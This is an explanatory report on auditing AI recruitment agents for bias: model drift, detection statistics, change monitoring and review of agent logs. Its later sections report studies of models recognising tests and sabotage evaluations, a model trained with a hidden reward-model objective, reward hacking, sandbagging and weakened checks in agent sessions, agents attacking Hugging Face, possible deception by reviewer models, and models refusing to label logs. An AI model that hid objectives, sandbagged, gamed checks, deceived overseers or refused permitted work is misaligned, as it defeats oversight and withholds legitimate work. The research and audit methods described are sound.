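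Two kinds of change can make a bias audit out of date. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the model's outputs change, for instance because the provider has added a safety filter or changed its hardware. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

### The same name, different results

Only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, was still available in September 2026 under the name Facchini had used a year earlier. That name includes a date, which is meant to identify a fixed version. In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from the prestigious universities about €130,000 on average and other founders about €113,000. In 2026, the averages were about €122,000 and €109,000.

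Facchini reports these gaps as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The 2025 gap was €16,950 and the standard deviation about €36,000, so d was 0.47. The audit measured nine effects in all, including these five:

| Effect on the amount offered by GPT-4.1 (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
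| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name, compared with White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the nine effects changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single change is weaker. If each of the 5,400 calls counts as separate evidence, the fall in the university premium and the disappearance of the French premium are both significant. But the calls used only 36 names, and a result about those names may not hold for others. When Facchini treated each name as one piece of evidence and corrected for testing nine effects at once, no single change was significant (p = 0.13 for the French premium and 0.59 for the university premium).

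The joint result may also be less secure than it looks. Its p-value matches the result of a standard formula that tends to give values that are too small when there are as few as 36 names. For the single effects, Facchini used a resampling method better suited to small numbers.

The October run is better evidence that something changed. GPT-4.1's university premium hardly changed over five weeks, but it changed ten times as much over the year. The French premium changed four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The effect of being female changed no more over the year than over the five weeks, so ordinary variation could explain that change. These comparisons rely on one repeat, whose results may have been unusually close to those of the run before it.

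The university premium, the audit's main figure, fell by nearly a quarter in euros. An exploratory breakdown shows that a single pair of universities accounts for the drop, which the average alone does not reveal. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's advantage over Sussex stayed at about €17,000 and Tsinghua's over Harbin stayed below €5,000.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what happened, because in 2025 Facchini's software didn't save the record of which model had answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer went back that far. Version drift and a silent replacement of the model are both plausible explanations.

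### The same bias in another form

The other three models were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the platform that Facchini used for DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it. An investment fund that relied on one of them would have had to switch models, so Facchini compared each of the four original models with a newer one from the same provider. Facchini added Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, with no earlier model in the study to compare it with.

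In all 16 runs on the original pitch, founders from prestigious universities got more money (d between 0.17 and 0.88), and women got more than men. When six models judged six different pitches, the university premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that the models show the same premium because they learned from similar data, which reflect investors' past behavior.

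The successors nevertheless differed from the originals in all four pairs when Facchini tested the nine effects together. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 funded 62.3% of founders from prestigious universities and 55.5% of the others, while its successor funded 90.7% and 57.2%. The impact ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.63, which would be a change from passing the four-fifths rule to clearly failing it if university were a protected characteristic. But among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

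Mistral's premium rose from d = 0.23 to d = 0.51, even though the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The standardised figure rose because the newer model's offers varied much less, so the gap was divided by a smaller standard deviation. An auditor should therefore report the raw gap alongside any standardised one.

For three of the pairs, Facchini measured the successor a year after the original, so the passage of time may explain some of the difference. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day. They differed on the nine effects taken together, but the change in their university premium was not significant after correction.

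### A change within five weeks

Claude Fable 5.1 changed much faster. Between September and October 2026, its gap between the two kinds of university grew from about €37,000 to about €71,000, and d rose from 0.71 to 0.88. This change was significant even by the stricter test. The share of offers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini had not changed the code or the settings, and every response carried the same model name.

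It isn't clear whether this change was lasting. The first five rounds of the October run took 48 minutes and the other twenty took only 18, so serving conditions may have varied during the run. Facchini ran only one repeat per model, so he can't estimate how much Claude's results normally vary. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason for caution, because its premium appeared to halve over the same five weeks but had moved about as much within a single run in September.

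GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's newer model and Mistral's newer model showed no significant change. The sixth model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, could no longer be tested because Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. An audit from 14 September had therefore described the model served under that name for only 24 days.

### What providers promise

Facchini checked whether providers promise to warn customers before such changes, classifying 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models. The notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

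| Firm | Notice promised | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Providers can also withdraw these promises at any time by editing the documentation that contains them. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, and all let the firm change or end the service.

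These periods cover product drift, but version drift usually comes with no date. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms, so the retailer should ask for a notice clause rather than assume it can't get one.

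### A theory of why audits expire

Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring. It holds that the life of an audit result depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of similar models, and on who controls changes to the model. For a bias that belongs to the class, in a model that the provider controls, the theory makes four propositions:

1. Class persistence: the bias remains when the provider changes the model.
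2. Object-bound expiry: the evidence describes one particular model, so version drift or product drift makes it out of date even if the bias remains.
3. Unobservable expiry: neither the organisation using the model nor the regulator can see from the evidence or the model's response when this happens, and no provider has to announce it.
4. Misanchored accountability: the organisation ends up explaining a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

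One proposed remedy is for auditors to test a property across a provider's successive models. Another is to require providers to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which model produced it. An organisation that runs a model with public weights on its own computers avoids the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

The first proposition is the hardest to test, because the main evidence that a bias belongs to a class is that it persists. Facchini chose the university premium as the test case partly because it was large and present in every model. But GPT-4.1's premium for French names was also substantial in 2025, and it had disappeared a year later. An auditor who finds a bias today therefore can't easily tell which class it belongs to.

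The second proposition is close to true by definition, since a result about one model needn't describe another. The data also show how quickly the results change and by how much. The third proposition is too strong, because a few hundred responses can often reveal a change that a single response may not.

Facchini also developed the theory and three of its four hypotheses after collecting the 2025 and September 2026 data. The direction of the fourth hypothesis, that the premium would hold for every pitch, was fixed in advance. The premium held in most combinations but not all. The results are therefore consistent with the theory but are not an independent test of it.

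The results apply only partly to a recruitment agent. Each decision was a single call with no memory, tools or system prompt, so the study covers changes in the model but not in the rest of an agent. A scaffold might amplify a change in the model or hide it. University is also not a protected characteristic, and an investor could argue that an Oxford degree is informative about a founder, so Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair. The effects of gender and origin are closer to what discrimination law covers, but nobody checked how people perceive the 36 names, and each origin group had only six names.

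### Bias across five generations of models

If a class of models had a stable bias, it should look similar from one generation to the next. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, examined this using the people that models invent instead of the decisions they make. They asked 12 models to brainstorm diverse user profiles, 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. Every profile had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

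The researchers then measured how closely each of the first four attributes was linked to each of the last four, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the attributes were unrelated. V ranges from 0, for no link, to 1, for the strongest possible link. If half of the profiles are men and half are women, and a model gives the job of engineer to 60% of the men and 40% of the women, V is 0.2. To compare attributes with different numbers of categories, the researchers rescaled V so that a score above 1 counts as very high.

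The score, averaged over the 16 pairs of attributes, fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.707 for GPT-4 and 0.678 for GPT-4o. It then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes made no significant difference in the six models the researchers tested it on. They conclude that organisations should treat model upgrades as "fairness risk events" and run audits before and after each one.

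That advice is sound, but the rise doesn't necessarily mean newer models treat people worse. The score counts any link between attributes, whether it repeats a stereotype or reverses one. In the earlier GPT models, an average of 3.7% of lesbian characters worked in IT and software. In GPT-5 the figure was 22%, higher than for gay men. The models also made no decisions about anyone. The audit does show that a family of models can keep linking identity to occupation even as the specific links change, so the direction of a bias in one generation is an unreliable guide to its direction in the next.

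### How many decisions it takes to detect drift

All these comparisons are difficult partly because detecting a change in a gap takes much more data than detecting the gap itself. Suppose the retailer's agent invites 51% of men and 49% of women in one audit, and 53% and 47% in the next, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 6. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the growth.

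Let n be the number of decisions per group on each date. Near a selection rate of 50%, each of the four rates has a variance of 0.25/n. The change in the gap combines all four rates, so its variance is four times as large, or 1/n, and its standard error is 1/√n. The growth of 4 points has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the chance of detection. This gives

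n = (2.8 / 0.04)² = 4,900

The auditor needs about 4,900 decisions per group per date, or 19,600 altogether. Detecting a 4-point gap on a single date would take about 2,450 per group, a quarter as many decisions in total.

Matched profiles reduce the number of applications needed. If the auditor submits the same applications under both kinds of name and on both dates, the differences between strong and weak applications cancel out, leaving only the noise floor. Two decisions on unrelated applications differ half the time when the selection rate is 50%. If two decisions on the same application differ only 10% of the time, the variance falls to about a fifth, and 980 applications are enough, each submitted four times.

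Extra calls can't make up for having too few names or applications. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini could detect a change of 0.10 in the university premium for the 36 names in the study. A conclusion about names in general required a change of 0.18, and effects of origin required a change of between 0.26 and 0.35, even before correction for testing several effects. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add names before adding repeats.

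A model's reactions to meaningless details can change too. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined how further training affects which speakers a model believes when it checks facts. Training changed the models' reaction to a speaker's favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as large as the apparent effect of the speaker's job. The paper argues that an effect of 1 to 3 points on one attribute can't be interpreted without comparing it to the effect of a meaningless one. Facchini's audit had no meaningless attribute for this comparison. The retailer's auditor could add several, such as whether an applicant's phone number ends in an odd or even digit, and check whether the gap between men and women has changed by more than the gaps for these attributes.

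### Why constant re-testing causes false alarms

Testing more often to catch sudden changes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agent never changes and each test has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% with monthly tests and 93% with weekly tests.

One way to correct for repeated testing is to make each test stricter. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) examined a version that halves the permitted risk of a false alarm with every test. By the twelfth test, the p-value has to be below about 0.00001, so a real change may go undetected for a long time. They propose instead a sequential test that lets the auditor look at the results after every decision and stop at any point.

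The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is fair:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, she chooses a stake λ, based only on earlier results.
3. If the agent invites only the man, her money is multiplied by 1 + λ. If it invites only the woman, her money is multiplied by 1 − λ. Otherwise it stays the same.
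4. If she ever reaches €20, she reports a disparity.

If the agent treats both groups equally, the bets are fair and her money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of reaching €20 to 1 in 20, however long she continues. Suppose instead that the agent invites 60% of men and 50% of women. It invites only the man in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. With a stake of 0.2, her money grows by about 1% per pair, so she typically reaches €20 after about 300 pairs. In practice, she has to learn the best stake as she goes, which takes longer.

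Chugg and colleagues also let the auditor ignore small gaps by betting that the disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is the gap found in the last audit, the method tests whether the gap has grown. In an experiment with census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the switch and kept its rate of false alarms within the limit, while ordinary tests repeated without a correction produced far too many false alarms. The betting test can miss a disparity that appears only briefly.

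*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar sequential test to changes in a model's toxicity and translation quality. The test also has an adjustable tolerance, and it detected changes using hundreds of prompts.

Factories have long used another sequential method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which suits a gap that may start to grow at any time. Suppose the normal gap is 2 points and the auditor wants to know if it reaches 6. Each week she subtracts 4 points (halfway between the two) from the measured gap and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The total keeps falling back towards zero while the true gap is 2, but rises by about 2 points a week once the gap is 6.

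If she tests 250 men and 250 women each week and raises the alarm when the total reaches 20 points, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every seven years and detects the change after about ten weeks. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Unlike the betting test, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. But its total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay its response to a new problem. In the betting test, the bettor may have lost most of her money by then. CUSUM also depends on knowing the normal gap, so the first audit has to measure it well.

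### Checking which model is answering

Running 500 hiring tests a week is expensive. It costs far less to check whether the model itself has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the characters or tokens match, and then calculate

distance = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

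If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets is about zero. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing a model to save money.

The researchers used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models, and each check cost less than $1. Some services were as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. A retailer that rents a private model has no published original to compare with, but it can save a set of answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with those.

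Passing the test doesn't prove that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on firms that resell access to well-known models, and warns that it covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

Cheaper checks make hourly monitoring possible. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that sends a model the single letter "x", records those probabilities for the first token of the reply, and compares their averages over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. In laboratory tests, the check could detect a single step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. At six of the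 providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 suspected changes per service per year.

Only 23% of the services on one large marketplace report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest, which uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned down as far as possible, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that it returns only one. The researchers tried this on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them.

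They also give an example of what such monitoring could catch. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

None of these checks measures bias. A harmless hardware change could trigger one, and a model could become more biased without much change in its response to the letter "x". The checks also cover only the model, so they can't detect a bad rule that the agent has saved in its memory.

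### Deciding when to audit again

Facchini argues that events should trigger new audits, rather than a fixed timetable like New York City's, under which a result can be used for up to a year. A retirement notice, an announced redirect or a change in the version record would each require a new test. A simple calculation supports this. If a provider changes a model at random, once a year on average, then with yearly audits the model will have changed since its latest audit about 37% of the time. Quarterly audits would reduce this to 12%, but would cost four times as much.

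Repeating the audit only after certain events is not enough. Version drift often happens without an announcement, and an agent can also become less fair because its notes or the mix of applicants have changed, which no provider would know about. An organisation that decides for itself which events count also has a reason to call a change minor. The retailer would do better to check the model every day and run a full audit whenever the check or a notice indicates a change, and at least once a quarter regardless. It should keep the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

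When a provider does announce a retirement, the retailer should test the old and new models on the same day, while both still work. This avoids the year-long gap between the two models in three of Facchini's four comparisons. The audit has to start early enough to leave time for fixes. For GPT-4.1, customers had from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 to test a replacement, fix any new disparity and move their systems over.

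## Records of agents at work, and how reliably auditors read them

A repeated test shows how an agent handles cases that an auditor invented. The result is useful only if the agent handles real cases the same way, and an agent that can tell a test from real work might not. An auditor can check by comparing test results with the agent's log, but logs are often far too long for people to read, and the AI models that read them for auditors make mistakes.

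### Telling a test from real work

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether AI models would deliberately do safety research badly. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while another model played the user and produced the results of tool calls. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

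The result is less reassuring if the models recognised that they were being tested. Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what it recognised.

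The researchers also asked the three Claude models directly which of two records came from a test. On simulated ordinary coding tasks, taken from the institute's own use of a coding agent, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. On sensitive safety research, the models could usually pick out the test, often because the stakes were higher than in everyday work. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from awareness caused by the task itself, which may be unavoidable.

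An auditor of the recruitment agent has an advantage because the agent's everyday tasks are already in its log. She can copy them into a test environment, as the institute did with coding tasks. A test that asks the agent to rank 40 applicants for a shop job will look like its ordinary work, while a test of some rare crisis is harder to disguise.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, although the usual worry is that models behave better when watched.

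The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score. Telling it correctly what the test measured raised the score substantially, and telling it something incorrect lowered the score. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess. A recruitment agent that mistook a fairness test for a speed test might skip checks that it would make at work, and an auditor who saw only the test would report a fault that doesn't affect real applicants.

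Neither study examined discrimination, but both give auditors reason to compare tests with records before trusting either. Developers have begun to combine the two. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

### Values in real conversations

Records can also show which values a model expresses in ordinary use, outside questionnaires. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They discarded the purely factual ones, which left 308,210. They then used a language model to identify the values Claude expressed in each conversation. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to influence a reply.

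This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Other values depended on the subject. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed history. It strongly resisted the user's values in about 3% of conversations, mostly when the user wanted something harmful. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values that Anthropic had not intended, such as dominance and amorality, and the researchers suspected that users had got round the model's safeguards.

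This method appeals to auditors because it starts from what people really ask and doesn't need a list of values drawn up in advance. But it measures only what a model expresses in conversation, and a recruitment agent could write warmly and respectfully to every applicant while rejecting one group more often. The researchers also used a Claude model to label Claude's values, and its labels may be biased towards the values that its own training encouraged.

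One week of conversations can't show drift, and it isn't clear that anyone has repeated the study on a later model with the same method. A repeat would have to separate changes in the model from changes in how people use it. Suppose a model expresses transparency in 30% of conversations about work and 10% of conversations about personal life. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall figure is 20%. If work makes up 80% of conversations a year later, the figure rises to 26%, even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor can correct for this by comparing conversations of the same kind, or by weighting the second year's results by the first year's mix.

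The labelling model can change too. The auditor should keep a sample of the old conversations and have the new model relabel them. If the new model finds more transparency in the same text than the old one did, some of the apparent drift comes from the change of model.

### A month in charge of a shop

The recruitment agent works for months, much longer than a conversation lasts. The best-known public record of one agent doing one job for weeks is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's goal was to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes, talked to customers on the office messaging system, and asked Andon Labs staff to do the physical work.

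The agent lost money. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When one customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. This resembles the experiments in which messages from people with no authority over an agent's goal pulled the agent away from it, except that these were real customers who wanted lower prices.

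The strangest change began at the end of March, when the agent described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee corrected it, its replies sounded annoyed. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that it had no body. The agent then wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place, explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or ended.

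The record shows that such an episode can happen in ordinary work, which no questionnaire would have predicted. It can't show how often this happens, because with one episode in one run, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100% of such runs. There was also no comparison shop with the same agent and less persistent customers, and the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent. The discounts may not count as drift, since the agent gave in to customers throughout and may just have been bad at bargaining.

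In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and another agent acted as manager. The losses largely ended, but the model, the tools and the organisation had all changed, so the record doesn't show which changes helped.

The shop may also have had a fairness problem. People who haggled paid less, so if men haggled more than women, women paid more on average. Nobody could tell from the accounts whether this happened without also having a record of who bought what at which price.

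### Searching for a planted objective

It is hard to judge whether auditors can find a model's faults when nobody knows what those faults are. One solution is to plant a fault and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective that it would not disclose.

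The objective concerned reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

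Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and looked for telltale patterns in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not identify the objective.

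The retailer's auditor is in the same position as the fourth team, so that team's failure is discouraging. But it was only one team, and another with the same access might have succeeded. The exercise was also easier for the other three teams because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. An objective that an agent picks up gradually from store managers' complaints won't come with such documents, although the log will contain the complaints.

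The same design would work for discrimination. Someone could secretly alter a copy of the recruitment agent to take four points off applicants from one group, then check whether the auditors notice. Morla and colleagues did something similar in software when they calculated how large a shift their benchmark could detect.

### When misconduct is rare

Many auditors now use a language model to read logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well this works on agents' transcripts that had been collected by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and labelled for misconduct by people. The models tested as reviewers were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

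The reviewers looked for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% for reward hacking, with GPT-5 as the reviewer, and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

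The sandbagging figure is less trustworthy because the cases were synthetic. Typically, someone had instructed a model to sabotage a task and then cut those instructions out of its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being instructed to might leave quite different traces, and nobody knows whether the reviewers would recognise them.

Even with the 98% detection rate, most alerts are false when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year, of which 1,000 involve misconduct. A reviewer that catches 98% of these finds 980, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 good runs, or 49,950. Fewer than one alert in 50 is real. If a person needs ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 8,500 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work.

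The table shows how this changes with the amount of misconduct, for the same reviewer and the same million runs.

| Bad runs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 16.5% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 68.5% |

OpenTools reports three false alarms for every two real catches. A reviewer with these error rates would produce that ratio if about one run in 30 were bad. Das and colleagues' monitor of agents' reasoning has the same difficulty.

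Passing every alert to a second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, a second reviewer with the same error rates would leave 960 real cases and about 2,500 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real. Two models trained on similar data will probably misread many of the same transcripts, so the second review would remove far fewer false alarms.

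Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate relies on a simple correction. If a is the share of runs that the reviewer flags, d its detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share of bad runs is

p = (a − f)/(d − f)

In the example with 1,000 bad runs, the reviewer flags 5.093% of runs, and the formula gives (0.05093 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the auditor has to know the false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. If it is really 4.9% and she believes it is 5%, the reviewer flags 4.993% of runs and the estimate is slightly below zero. When 10% of runs are bad, the same error changes the estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. The method therefore suits common faults much better than rare ones, and an auditor has to measure the false-alarm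 rate on her own agent's logs rather than use one from a published test.

Checking for missed cases is just as hard. In the first row of the table, the 949,070 runs without an alert include 20 bad ones. A person who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the bad ones. It takes less work to plant known cases in the log without telling the reviewer and measure how many the reviewer misses.

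Stricter definitions reduce false alarms. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce. Zhang counted a case as severe only if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences. In a public collection, agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened checks on their work without the user's permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

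These low rates imply that the judge's false-alarm rate for severe cases is well below 5%, since a judge with a 5% rate would have flagged about 5% of sessions even if every agent had behaved perfectly. The difference between the two collections shows that a rate from one workplace is a poor guide to the rate in another. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

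Replacing the model that reads the logs can also cause problems. Hall and Thompson wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. Changing the prompt would probably have solved this, but they kept it so that their results would stay comparable with earlier ones. An auditor who relies on one model to read logs every quarter needs a plan in case its successor refuses.

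### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The largest public review of agents' logs followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

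Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to finish one of 3 million tokens (about 2.25 million words), and more than 100 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise the agents' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

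Wijk and colleagues state three doubts about their AI assistants.

- **Undetected errors.** One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The researchers found these mistakes only after some time and expect that there are others.
- **Borrowed perspective.** The assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of them described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.
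- **Possible deception.** GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

The investigators tried to check the AI assistants' work by hand, but the assistants wrote well over a thousand pages, and short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

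Using a company's model to review that company's own agents creates a conflict of interest. The retailer's auditor could partly avoid this by having another provider's model read the log, and comparing its findings with those of the agent's own model on a sample. Where the findings differ greatly, a person would need to read the original log.

Which records the auditor receives matters as much as who reads them. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen that way can't show what the other agents were doing. After the researchers raised the problem in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though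 parts of many transcripts were missing.

The retailer's auditor could use the same check by picking 100 rejection emails from the mail server and looking for each one in the agent's log. If 12 are missing, the log is incomplete, and she needs to find out whether the missing rejections have anything in common. The retailer should also store the log where the agent can't edit it. According to its list of publications, METR argued in October 2026 that the tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure.

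### How much outsiders get to see

Six days is short by METR's own standard. In July 2026, before the Hugging Face investigation began, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and to need deep access, but suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

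The investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind and did not cover the company's remedies. METR has since published a proposal on how the public could learn more about the risk of people losing control of the most advanced AI.

Some reviewers see much less than this. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's account of its evidence can test the company's reasoning but not the evidence itself.

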